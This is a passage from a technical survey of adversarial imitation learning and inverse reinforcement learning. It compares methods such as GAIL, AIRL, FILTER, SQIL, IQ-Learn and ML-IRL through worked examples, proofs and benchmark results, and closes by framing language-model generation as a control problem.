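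The hope is that the discriminator will generalise from very few recordings. *DiffAIL* (2023) tested this with a single expert trajectory, but compared methods by their best performance during training, which can make a method look better than it is, as with MPAIL2's best versions. Averaging over many noise levels also means running the network many times for each reward. DRAIL needs only one noise-removal step, which it runs once with the label "expert" and once with the label "learner" to compare the two errors. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) uses a version of DRAIL to train robots that walk and handle objects, and states that DRAIL overfits less than the ordinary discriminator and gives a more robust reward.

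### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

While most of this research improved the discriminator, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) looked for a better way to turn its output into a reward. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, they started from four known formulas, including GAIL's, and gave a language model pairs of formulas with their scores so that it could write new ones in code. They trained a policy with each new formula and scored the formula by how closely the policy's behaviour matched the expert's. Unlike Eureka, which wrote rewards for particular tasks, this search needs no outside measure of success, because the demonstrations provide one.

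The search used only a simplified version of the arcade game Space Invaders. The formula it found still outperformed the human-designed ones on other games and on simulated robots, averaged over 16 runs, and it worked with a learning algorithm that the search had not used. Chirra and colleagues attribute this to a more informative reward during training. The formula lacks the theoretical guarantees of the older ones, and the search has to train a complete policy for every candidate. But the search only has to be run once, because the discovered formula can be reused.

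*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) addresses the problem of the cloned policy that quickly gets worse. It trains the reward along with the policy before any interaction, so the policy no longer starts with an untrained reward. It reports better results than cloning and five other methods on eight simulated control tasks. The experts were again reinforcement learning agents, so Orsini and colleagues' warning about artificial demonstrations also applies.

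In theory, neither cloning nor adversarial imitation generally needs fewer demonstrations. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) finds that halving the permitted error takes about twice as many demonstrations when outcomes are certain and four times as many when they are random, and notes that analyses of cloning give the same rates. Cloning fits the expert's policy directly, while the adversarial method searches over rewards and learns the dynamics by interacting with the environment. The adversarial method should therefore need fewer demonstrations when the reward is much simpler than the policy, as Abbeel and Ng argued.

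Experiments have not settled the question either. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still finds few systematic comparisons of cloning and adversarial imitation under controlled conditions. In *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024) say that methods are hard to compare because evaluation is not standardized.

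The walking tasks are also limited because they test the learner under the same conditions it trained in, as Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) describe in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*. A Hopper policy that scores 1.01 has matched the expert on the same body and ground it trained with. Gavenski and Rodrigues propose mazes whose walls, start and goal can change between training and testing, so repeating the demonstrated path is no longer enough.

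## Changed mazes and changed bodies: adversarial IRL that keeps the reward

As a GAIL learner comes to match the expert, its discriminator loses information about the task. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) presented a form of discriminator that avoids this and proved that training with it is equivalent to guided cost learning. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) turned the idea into a practical algorithm, adversarial IRL (AIRL), and tested whether the rewards it learned still worked after a wall had moved or a robot had lost the use of two legs.

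### A discriminator that contains the policy

The ideal discriminator is again p/(p + q), where p is the probability density of the expert's trajectories and q that of the learner's. (D is now the probability that a trajectory came from the expert, the reverse of GAIL's convention.) Nobody can usually compute q for an image generator, so its discriminator has to learn the whole fraction. A policy, however, gives the probability of each of its actions. Finn, Christiano and colleagues therefore insert q as a known number and let the network learn only p, in the maximum entropy form:

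D(τ) = (1/Z) exp(−c(τ)) / [ (1/Z) exp(−c(τ)) + q(τ) ]

They prove the equivalence in three steps:

1. The Z that minimises the discriminator's classification loss is the importance sampling estimate of the partition function.
2. With this Z, the gradient for the cost c is the same as in guided cost learning.
3. The generator's loss is the expected cost minus the entropy, plus a constant, which is what guided cost learning's controller minimises.

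The three robot runs from the plate section had costs of 1, 2 and 5 and densities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Under the maximum entropy model, an expert would produce them with probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the discriminator's output D is 0.88, 0.47 and 0.02. Once the robot produces each run as often as the expert does, D is 0.5 for all three, but the costs in the discriminator's formula are still 1, 2 and 5. GAIL's discriminator has no separate cost term, so the costs cannot be recovered from it.

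### From whole trajectories to single steps

The equivalence paper contains no experiments. Fu and colleagues ran its algorithm on four simulated tasks with 50 demonstrations each, and it worked only on the simplest, a pendulum. On the four-legged Ant it scored 461, compared with 1,359 for GAIL and 1,538 for the expert.

When a discriminator judges whole trajectories, small differences in probability compound, because a trajectory's probability is a product with one factor per step. If the model's and the policy's probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction at each of 100 steps, their ratio for the whole trajectory is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130. A few trajectories can then dominate the estimates, which vary widely between batches. Judging whole trajectories also leaves few examples, since 50 demonstrations of 100 steps contain 5,000 steps but only 50 trajectories. Fu and colleagues found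 that a discriminator trained on trajectories easily overfits.

AIRL judges single steps instead:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [ exp f(s, a) + π(a|s) ]

Like GAIL, adversarial IRL alternates between training the discriminator and improving the policy with TRPO, without fully solving the control problem for each new reward. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s), so the policy maximises the total of f plus its own entropy. The discriminator also trains on samples from the previous 20 rounds, because a reward trained only on the latest policy's samples can stop penalising the mistakes of earlier policies. On the same four tasks, this version did about as well as GAIL.

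At the optimum, the learner matches the expert and D is 0.5 everywhere. Then exp f equals the expert's policy π_E, and by the maximum causal entropy formulas

f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

This difference is the advantage, which measures how good an action is compared with the other actions available in the same state. It is minus infinity for an action the expert never takes. This helps explain why *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, a documentation page for the widely used software library imitation, requires an expert whose policy is somewhat random.

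The advantage is a poor reward to use in a changed environment. In the two-state world, an expert with γ = 0.9 earns 1 per step in B and nothing in A, and acts with some randomness. From either state, it heads for B with probability 0.71. The advantage is therefore −0.34 for "move" in A and for "stay" in B, and −1.24 for the other two choices. Now suppose the actions swap effects, so that "move" keeps the agent where it is and "stay" takes it to the other state. An agent trained on the advantage still prefers "move" in A, which now keeps it there, and "stay" in B, which now takes it to A. It therefore spends most of its time in A, the state the expert avoided.

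### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu and colleagues' remedy is to split f into a reward g that depends only on the state and a potential-based shaping term with its own network h:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

In the two-state world, g is 0 for A and 1 for B, and h is 12.41 for A and 13.41 for B. Moving from A to B gives 0 + 0.9 · 13.41 − 12.41 = −0.34, as before, and staying in B gives 1 + 0.9 · 13.41 − 13.41, which is also −0.34. After training, the engineer keeps g and discards h. With the wires crossed, an agent that plans with g learns to press "stay" in A and "move" in B, so it reaches B and stays there.

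Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under all the dynamics in question. They prove that AIRL recovers

g(s) = r(s) + constant, h(s) = V(s) + constant

where r is the true reward, under four assumptions: r depends only on the state, every action has a certain outcome, the dynamics are "decomposable", and training reaches the optimum. They also prove a converse, that a reward has to be state-only to be disentangled for all possible dynamics.

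Decomposability concerns which states the agent can choose between. Two states are linked if some third state leads to both in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If two state-only rewards produce the same policy, they can differ only by a shaping term whose potential is equal for all linked states. When all states are linked, the potential is constant, so the rewards differ only by a constant.

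Gleave and Toyer show that ordinary grid worlds can fail this condition. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard and every action moves the agent to a neighbouring cell, the agent lands on a white cell every second step whatever it does. An extra reward on all the white cells therefore cannot be inferred from its behaviour. Adding a "stay" action fixes this. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether the standard robot benchmarks are decomposable.

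They consider the other assumptions strong too. AIRL has no general guarantee of reaching the optimum. When outcomes are random, two actions can lead to the same next state with different probabilities, and no function of s and s′ can then give each action its own advantage. The unknown constant is harmless only if the task never ends, and the original AIRL learns no reward for what happens after an episode ends.

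Some tasks also have no state-only reward. Suppose a road has two equally good lanes and a driver dislikes changing lanes, so in either lane they stay put 70% of the time. Under a state-only reward, the benefit of staying over changing is

in the left lane: γ · [V(left) − V(right)]

in the right lane: γ · [V(right) − V(left)]

With a state-only reward, the advantage of staying in one lane is the negative of the advantage of staying in the other, so staying cannot be better in both. The closest fit puts no penalty on lane changes and predicts that the driver will change lanes half the time. Adding the previous lane to the state solves the problem, but an engineer has to think of it. The restriction may also explain why the state-only version scored 892 on HalfCheetah in Fu and colleagues' imitation tests, while the unrestricted version scored 1,840.

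### A moved wall and two disabled legs

For the transfer tests, Fu and colleagues learned a reward in one environment, froze it and trained a new policy on it in another. In the maze, a point had to go round a wall on the left during training and on the right afterwards. In the other task, a four-legged robot learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table shows average scores over five runs in the changed environments:

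| What the researchers transferred | Maze with moved wall | Robot with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward for states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Trajectory-based method, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAIL's policy, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. The reward that depended on both states and actions favoured the old path, which the wall now blocked. With the state-only reward, the damaged robot learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. It still earned only 41% of the score achieved by training on the true reward. The GAIL row shows direct policy transfer, since Fu and colleagues did not train a new policy on GAIL's discriminator.

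These results are good evidence that a learned reward can transfer to a changed maze or body when a copied policy cannot. But they cover only two changes, and in both tasks the goal was to reach a place or move in a direction, which suits a state-only reward.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Training a new policy takes many interactions, so it would be convenient to compare the learned reward with the true one directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC for this purpose. It first removes any shaping:

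C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·m(s′) − m(s) − γ·M

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s, over actions and next states drawn from fixed distributions, and M is the average of m over all states. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards and turns it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change ρ, so these changes don't affect the distance either.

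The original and shaped rewards for the two-state world in the grid-world section look contradictory, with a correlation of −0.71 across the four possible steps. After the conversion, both rewards are 0.45 for every step that ends in B and −0.45 for every step that ends in A, so the distance between them is 0.

*STARC* (2023) proves that a small distance under EPIC, or any measure of its type, doesn't guarantee a small loss in performance. For example, suppose two rewards have opposite aims, and both also include a term that is 1,000 when a coin lands heads and −1,000 when the same coin lands tails. The term averages zero whatever the agent does, so the best policies remain opposite, but it dominates the correlation and brings the distance close to 0. Calculating the distance exactly also requires every possible transition, so it is feasible only in small environments, according to *Reward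 Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025). Training a new policy therefore remains the more direct test.

### Does AIRL's reward transfer reliably?

Several later papers reported that AIRL transferred badly, even with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that needs fewer interactions than TRPO. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) attribute this to SAC, which they find speeds up imitation but harms the recovered reward. SAC adds a bonus for randomness, and they prove that the recovered reward then includes a term with the expert's action probabilities, which depend on the original environment.

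They recommend learning the reward with PPO, a method similar to TRPO, and using SAC only to train the new policy. They tested this on three pairs of mazes and on robots with disabled or lengthened legs. In all five cases, the new policy performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward, while rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. The good results held for rewards saved at six points late in training, so they did not depend on stopping at a lucky moment. Learning the reward took about 4 million interactions in the mazes and 9 million for the robot, and each new environment needs another training run.

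The experiments support this recommendation better than the proof does, because the proof assumes an expert who doesn't value randomness. Fu and colleagues' theorem assumes that the expert does value it, in which case the model should include the bonus.

Zhang and colleagues also object to decomposability, using a three-state world where one state leads to any of the three with equal probability and the other two lead only to themselves. All three states are linked, but AIRL cannot determine the reward. The counterexample works when chance picks the next state, because behaviour then reveals nothing, but the linking argument holds if the agent picks it. Gleave and Toyer's version of the theorem excludes the problem by requiring deterministic transitions.

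*Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a comparison less favourable to AIRL. Its method, TRIRL, avoids adversarial training. After each change to the reward, it improves the policy only within a limited region around the old one, then shrinks the reward change until the new policy is optimal for the resulting reward. This keeps the policy and reward matched without solving a complete control problem in every round. New policies trained on TRIRL's reward had a normalised score of 0.98 in the original maze and 0.96 in a changed one. With AIRL's reward they scored 0.35 and 0.06, and the second figure varied greatly between runs. AIRL's near-perfect maze result is evidently hard to reproduce under other settings.

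All of these tests use artificial experts. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, learned rewards from 3,186 real voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells, froze each reward and trained a new agent to sail to destinations held out from training:

| Frozen reward | Voyages that reached the destination |
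|---|---|
| AIRL's state-only g | 81% |
| GAIL's discriminator | 62% |
| AIRL without the split | 59% |
| Random actions | 9% |

The split clearly helped. GAIL's discriminator did much better than its theory suggests, presumably because training never brought its output to 0.5 everywhere. The dynamics stayed the same, though, so the test covers only new destinations.

Agents that reached the destination also did not necessarily sail like the crews. When the researchers computed routes by soft value iteration, a linear maximum causal entropy reward gave the most realistic ones, which deviated by at most about 46 kilometres. But agents trained on that reward learned to loiter in areas where it was high, and their success rate fell from a peak of 38.5% to 17.5%. Routes computed from the reward that AIRL learned without the split were 12 to 14 times too long.

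### Watching the expert under several dynamics

AIRL's theorem doesn't apply if the true reward also depends on actions, and one environment is generally not enough to identify that reward. Cao and colleagues solve this by using two experts with sufficiently different dynamics, but they assume that the learner knows the experts' exact policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) extends their solution to rewards learned from demonstrations. It also shows that one expert can be enough if the dynamics change only slightly.

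*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose which environment to watch the expert in. For each available environment, the algorithm estimates how much the expert's behaviour would change with the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and it requests the next demonstration in the environment where the behaviour would change most. In theory, the algorithm should first go through all the environments in turn to get a rough estimate, but in practice it performed better without this warm-up.

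They tested it on random worlds with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations, from a set of ten environments or from just one of them, and then faced 1,000 new environments. The figures give the largest loss compared with the expert, multiplied by 100:

| Method | Evenly varied training set | Unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, chosen environments, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
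| IRL, environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

With demonstrations from a single environment, the learned reward did worse than copying the expert's policy, which is a serious problem for the usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies. The results with several environments support the argument well, at least in worlds this small.

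In a second test, on 100 random mazes, the algorithm did as well with 20 demonstrations as a method that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. If the expert wanders at random in such a maze, this shows that all the cells it can reach are equally good, which a successful run to a goal would not show.

This approach needs fewer demonstrations but more computation. Each reward update requires an optimal policy for every environment in use, so the inner loop returns and runs once per environment. This was practical for Villin and colleagues because their environments had at most 49 states.

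## Starting from the expert's states: removing the search inside the loop

GAIL and adversarial IRL never solve a complete control problem inside the loop, but they still needed millions of interactions to train simulated robots. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) attribute this to exploration. The learner searches for behaviour that earns reward, although the demonstrations already show which states the expert visits. They therefore start the learner's practice runs in states taken from the demonstrations.

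### A game between a policy and a reward chooser

Swamy and colleagues treat IRL as a game. One player picks a policy π. The other picks a reward function f from a permitted class and tries to make the expert look as superior as possible:

min over π, max over f of [ J(π_E, f) − J(π, f) ]

Here J is the expected total reward over T steps and π_E is the expert's policy. If the largest gap for any f in the class is 2, the learner's expected total is within 2 of the expert's under the true reward, provided the class contains that reward. Abbeel and Ng's matching of feature totals is the case where every f is a weighted sum of features.

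Maximum entropy IRL changes the reward gradually and finds the best policy for each new reward, whereas GAIL changes the policy gradually and refits the discriminator after each change. In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) explain why GAIL's small steps don't remove the search. Even if the algorithm found the true reward immediately, the learner would eventually have to find the best policy for it, which in the worst case means exploring the entire state space. In practice, the reward also changes during the search. Over the first 100,000 interactions of their test runs, the discriminator kept finding new differences between expert and learner, which increased the measured gap between them again.

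### How long the search can take

Swamy and colleagues use a tree to prove a lower bound on the number of interactions. At each of T steps, the learner chooses among |A| actions, each leading to a new branch, so the tree has |A|ᵀ endpoints. The expert always takes the leftmost branch. Every permitted reward is 1 at a single endpoint and 0 everywhere else, so a learner that starts at the root sees no reward until it happens to reach the right endpoint. Both standard ways of playing the game therefore need on the order of |A|ᵀ interactions to get within half of the best possible total.

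With four actions and 20 steps, that is 4²⁰, or about 10¹². The algorithms that Swamy and colleagues propose instead need at most on the order of

T³|A|² · log(|Π||F|/δ) / ε²

interactions per round, where |Π| and |F| are the numbers of permitted policies and rewards, δ is the chance of failure and ε is the permitted error. The first factor, T³|A|², is only 128,000 in this example. The constants and accuracy terms add a great deal to it, as a calculation below shows.

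The lower bound applies to algorithms that ignore the demonstrations while they search for a policy. It doesn't show that imitation is hard, since behavioural cloning would learn "always go left" without interacting with the environment. Real tasks are also rarely this hard to search. A discriminator usually gives some reward for partly correct behaviour, which is presumably how GAIL learned to run in 25 million steps.

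### Working backwards from the expert's last step

Knowing a few waypoints on the route through a maze makes the maze much easier to solve. The first algorithm, moment matching by dynamic programming (MMDP), uses the expert's states in this way:

1. Place the learner in states that the expert visited at the last step and try random actions. Choose the policy for this step that leaves the reward chooser the smallest gap to exploit.
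2. Place the learner in states from the step before, try random actions, and finish each run with the policy just learned. Choose a policy for this step too.
3. Continue backwards to the first step. The result is T policies, one for each step.

Suppose the reward in the tree is at the expert's endpoint. The learner tries four actions in each of 20 states, which takes 80 short runs and 840 interactions. If the reward chooser moves the reward to another endpoint, the learner will probably miss it, but the expert misses it too, and the learner only has to match the expert.

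Learning a separate policy for each step is impractical when a task lasts 1,000 steps, so the second algorithm, no-regret moment matching (NRMM), learns a single policy. For each practice run, it picks a random time, resets the learner to a state the expert visited at that time, takes one random action and then follows the current policy to the end. It updates the policy using the data from all rounds so far.

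### An error that grows with the square of the length

Practising from the expert's states can hide a serious mistake. Suppose a task lasts T = 100 steps, and the learner errs 10% of the time in the first state but never in the expert's later states. An error in the first state adds 1 to the loss on every remaining step. The average training error ε is only 0.1/100 = 0.001, because the other 99 steps have no error. But every real run begins in the first state, so the expected loss is about 10, or εT². Swamy and colleagues prove that εT² is the largest loss either algorithm can have. When the learner always practises from the real start, the loss grows only in proportion to T for a given training error.

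The squared term also makes MMDP's bound worse than blind search for short tasks. Under the bound, coming within half of the best total in the 20-step tree requires an ε of 0.5/20², or 0.00125. With δ = 0.05 and a hidden constant of 1, the formula then gives about 10¹⁴ interactions over MMDP's 20 rounds, compared with 10¹² for blind search. MMDP has the advantage in longer tasks. With 40 steps, the same calculation gives about 5 × 10¹⁶ interactions, compared with 10²⁴ for the search.

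Behavioural cloning has the same squared worst case as MMDP and needs no interactions, but MMDP's resets can help it choose actions that allow for its own later mistakes. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a track of three rows, on which the learner must stay in the top two. The expert always drives along the middle. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row. A cloned first step goes straight, as the expert did, so a slip puts the learner in the bottom row for the rest of the run. With a 10% chance of slipping and 100 steps, the average loss is 9.9. MMDP runs its later policies while choosing the first step, so it takes the possible slip into account and moves up a row first. A slip then takes it only to the middle row, where it loses nothing.

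### FILTER: mixing two kinds of start

Swamy and colleagues combine both kinds of practice in FILTER. With probability α, a practice run starts in one of the expert's states, and otherwise it starts normally. Setting α to 1 gives NRMM, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary IRL. The loss is at most the smaller of εT² and ε′T, where ε is the error from the expert's states and ε′ is the error from normal starts. A low average error over the mixture doesn't guarantee that either error is small, so the theory doesn't determine which α to use.

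The researchers tested FILTER on three simulated walking robots and on two versions of a large maze that a four-legged robot has to cross. For the walking tasks, every method received 25 demonstrations. Cloning matches the expert with that much data, so they made the tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. They compared FILTER mainly with a much improved version of GAIL. Over ten runs per method, FILTER found strong policies with significantly fewer interactions in four of the five environments.

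An α of 0.5 worked better than 1 for walking, perhaps because a robot has to get up to speed before it can copy the expert's gait. Lowering α gradually did no better than keeping it at 0.5. An α of 1 worked best in the mazes, where finding the way is the hard part.

When Ren and colleagues, including Gokul Swamy, who also co-wrote the original FILTER paper, ran FILTER on large mazes of the type used in the original experiments, it scored zero. They explain that the strongest original results had also relied on mixing the expert's recorded steps into the policy's training data. Resets alone were not enough on these mazes. Both papers measure only how well the policies perform, so neither shows whether the learned reward works in a changed environment.

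### When nobody can reset the world

Most simulators can load any state, but some can restart only from a fixed set of starting positions. In the physical world, nobody can place a robot in mid-stride with every joint moving at the right speed, or drop a car into a gap in motorway traffic. Even where resets are possible, the recordings must contain the complete state, and video does not capture all of it.

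Ren and colleagues therefore looked for a way to stay near the expert without resets. They noticed that the expert need not be optimal under the rewards the game produces, because each reward only has to rate the expert above the learner, and some quite different behaviour may score higher. A learner that searches for the optimum wastes time on such behaviour. They prove that the learner only needs to do as well as the expert on average over all the rounds, as long as the reward chooser also plays well.

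The first method, HyPE, trains the policy and its critic on a mixture of the learner's own steps and the expert's, so the critic trains on good states from the start, before the learner can reach them. The second, HyPER, also learns a model of the dynamics and resets the learner to the expert's states inside that model, so the real environment doesn't have to be reset to those states.

With 64 demonstrations of simulated walking, HyPE and HyPER both learned faster than FILTER, and the gap was larger on harder tasks. HyPE trained for a million interactions and HyPER for 150,000. In the large mazes, HyPE did better than earlier interactive methods but worse than cloning. HyPER beat cloning, and reached cloning's level with about a tenth of the interactions that HyPE needed even with real resets.

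HyPER needs enough data to learn an accurate model. With five demonstrations it did rather poorly, while HyPE still learned faster than the other model-free IRL methods. HyPER and HyPE both use the expert's actions, whereas FILTER can learn from states alone. Ren and colleagues recommend FILTER where resets are available, HyPER where the dynamics are easy to model, and HyPE otherwise.

*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) narrows the inner loop's search in another way. It uses offline reinforcement learning, which trains on stored data and assigns low values to behaviour the data doesn't cover. This keeps the search among policies that visit states similar to the expert's. The learner also uses a limited number of new runs to learn how to recover from its mistakes.

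### A reward of one for every recorded step

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) had already mixed the two kinds of data, and it also removed the reward chooser. It gives every step in the demonstrations a reward of 1 and every step the learner takes a reward of 0. An ordinary off-policy algorithm then trains on batches containing equal numbers of both kinds of step.

The fixed reward is enough to bring a learner back when it strays. In an endless task with γ = 0.9, a demonstrated state is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, if we ignore the bonus for randomness. A state one step away is worth 9 and a state two steps away 8.1, so the learner prefers actions that lead back to the demonstrations. Cloning doesn't produce this preference because it doesn't account for where actions lead. Reddy and colleagues show that SQIL is nearly equivalent to cloning plus a penalty that incorporates the dynamics.

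As the learner improves, its own steps come to resemble the expert's, yet they still enter the data with a reward of 0. The balanced batches limit this problem by keeping the average reward for expert-like behaviour at one half or more, and Reddy and colleagues advise stopping once the training error has settled. Across four image-based games and three other control tasks, SQIL outperformed cloning and was competitive with GAIL. But SQIL does not learn a reward function that could be reused, because its zeros and ones only mark whether the learner or the expert took a step.

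### One function for the policy and the reward

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, remove the game by learning a single function Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. In the maximum causal entropy model, Q determines the policy. It also determines a reward, because one can run the soft Bellman equation in reverse:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), where V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

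IQ-Learn adjusts Q to maximise

E_expert[ φ(r(s, a)) ] − (1 − γ) · E[ V(s₀) ]

where φ is a function that stops the rewards from growing without limit. The first term raises the reward on the expert's steps. The second lowers the value of the starting state s₀, which already equals the total that the learner expects, including its bonus for randomness. The algorithm can therefore compare expert and learner without an inner loop, and can even train on recordings alone. The objective has no false peaks if Q is a table with an entry for every state and action, though a neural network loses this guarantee.

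On Atari games, Garg and colleagues report scores three to seven times those of earlier methods with a third of the interactions. However, Ren and colleagues saw signs of unstable training on some walking tasks, as did Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*.

### Can a value function give back the reward?

Garg and colleagues find that the rewards implied by Q correlate strongly with the true ones, and conclude that IQ-Learn is a genuine IRL method. Zeng and colleagues object that Q depends on the dynamics and that a trained network satisfies the soft Bellman equation only roughly. Swamy and colleagues add that learning the dynamics as part of Q and then subtracting them is wasteful. Ren and colleagues doubt that such methods give consistent answers when the demonstrations come from agents with slightly different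 dynamics, such as cars whose wheels grip differently.

The two-state world from the previous section, where the expert earns 1 per step in B and nothing in A, helps separate these claims. Suppose IQ-Learn has found the exact Q. For "move" in A, Q is 12.07, and subtracting 0.9 · V(B) = 12.07 leaves the correct reward of 0. For "stay" in B, the same calculation gives 1, which is also correct. Now suppose the two actions swap effects and we repeat the calculation with the new dynamics. "Move" in A now keeps the agent in A, so the implied reward is 12.07 − 11.17 = 0.90, even though the expert avoided A. Whatever the dynamics, the calculation returns a reward that makes the old choice of actions optimal.

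An exact Q can therefore yield a correct reward only if the user extracts the reward with the original dynamics. Even then, as elsewhere in IRL, many Q functions fit the same policy, and the choice of φ determines which one is learned.

Zeng and colleagues keep a separate reward function and make the loop cheaper instead. Their algorithm, ML-IRL, alternates two steps:

1. Improve the policy once under the current reward.
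2. Run the policy, then raise the reward along an expert trajectory and lower it along the learner's.

Guided cost learning alternated between policy and reward updates in much the same way, so the new part is a proof that this works with nonlinear rewards. The policy improves quickly under a fixed reward, so if the reward changes slowly enough, the policy stays close to the best one for the current reward. The algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds to bring the squared slope of the objective down to ε, so halving ε takes about four times as many rounds. It approaches the best possible weights if the reward is a weighted sum of features, but may settle on a worse solution if the reward is a neural network.

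With one demonstration, the version of ML-IRL whose reward depends only on the state scored 5,390 on the humanoid, compared with 3,016 for GAIL and 5,351 for the expert. Zeng and colleagues then repeated Fu and colleagues' test of whether a reward learned on an intact four-legged robot still works on a damaged one. The table includes f-IRL, a method that matches how often the expert visits each state:

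| Source of the reward | Score on the damaged robot |
|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | −1.0 |
| Adversarial IRL | 130.3 |
| f-IRL | 156.5 |
| ML-IRL | 187.7 |
| True reward | 320.2 |

The figure for adversarial IRL is identical to the one Fu and colleagues published, so it probably comes from their paper. IQ-Learn failed, but the comparison doesn't show why. Its reward depends on both the state and the action, while the other three learned rewards depend only on the state. Adversarial IRL also failed in Fu and colleagues' test when its reward depended on actions too, so the form of the reward may matter as much as the use of a value function. Garg and colleagues' correlations support using IQ-Learn's reward to describe a task in its original setting, but they don't show that it can train a robot whose body has changed.

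### Matching features without an adversary

*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* gives up the reward function but also does without the expert's actions. Its method, SFM, trains a network to predict ψ(s, a), the discounted feature totals that follow from taking action a in state s. The next reward direction is then simply

w = ψ_expert − ψ_learner

where each term is the average total from the start. Abbeel and Ng's projection version used almost the same difference, but had to find the best policy for every new w. SFM takes one small policy step. The product ψ(s, a) · w directly gives the value of an action, so a change in the reward doesn't require a new critic.

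SFM also learns its features during training, so an engineer doesn't have to design them. The features that helped to predict the next state worked best overall.

The team tested SFM on ten simulated tasks, with one demonstration and a million interactions for each. A run took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. SFM's average score, scaled by the expert's, was 16% higher than that of its competitors. On a running task for a four-legged robot, SFM scored 672, compared with 434 for the best adversarial method and 175 for IQ-Learn. On a task with a two-legged runner, an adversarial method scored higher, at 782 to SFM's 649. When the researchers switched to a weaker learning algorithm, SFM's score on the four-legged task rose slightly to 706, while the scores of the two adversarial methods they retested fell to about 100.

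The direction w shrinks to zero as the learner comes to match the expert, so SFM, like GAIL, doesn't produce a lasting reward function. The team acknowledges that SFM doesn't solve the exploration problem in theory, and suggests combining it with expert resets.

### Making each planning problem easier

If the inner loop has to stay, an engineer can try to make each problem in it easier. In *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*, Cooke, Klyne and colleagues (2023) do this with potential-based shaping, which changes the rewards but not the best policy. In the two-state world, without randomness, the best totals are 9 from A and 10 from B. If these totals are used as the potential Φ, the shaped reward is 0 for each correct action and −0.9 for each wrong one. A learner can then choose correctly by looking one step ahead.

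Cooke and colleagues derive a compromise, which averages the best total reward achievable from a state and the total reward from taking the most promising action there and then acting randomly. In 500 runs of 50,000 steps on a 5 by 5 grid, a standard deep learning algorithm found the best policy faster on average with this shaping than without it. However, they computed the potential from the optimal values, which are known only once the problem is solved. They call the work a proof of concept, and it has not yet made any IRL algorithm more efficient.

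Known dynamics allow a more immediate saving in computation. *A Differential Dynamic Programming Framework for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaces trial and error in the inner loop with a numerical solver. The solver's intermediate results also show how the best trajectory would shift if the cost function changed, so one extra pass gives the gradient for the next update. The paper tests the method on four simulated robots and a real quadrotor. The method still solves a control problem in every round, and it needs smooth equations for the dynamics, which aren't available when a plate touches a dish rack.

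Of the 2026 systems from earlier sections, MPAIL2 saves interactions with a learned world model, as HyPER does, and policy-reward co-pretraining saves them by preparing the reward in advance. Neither system's finished reward has been shown to train a new policy in a changed environment, as trust region IRL's was in a maze.

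## Language models: rewards inferred from written answers

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This makes writing a control problem, like driving. The state is the text so far, including the user's question. The action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 in Meta's Llama 3). The dynamics append the chosen token to the text, and the episode ends when the model picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

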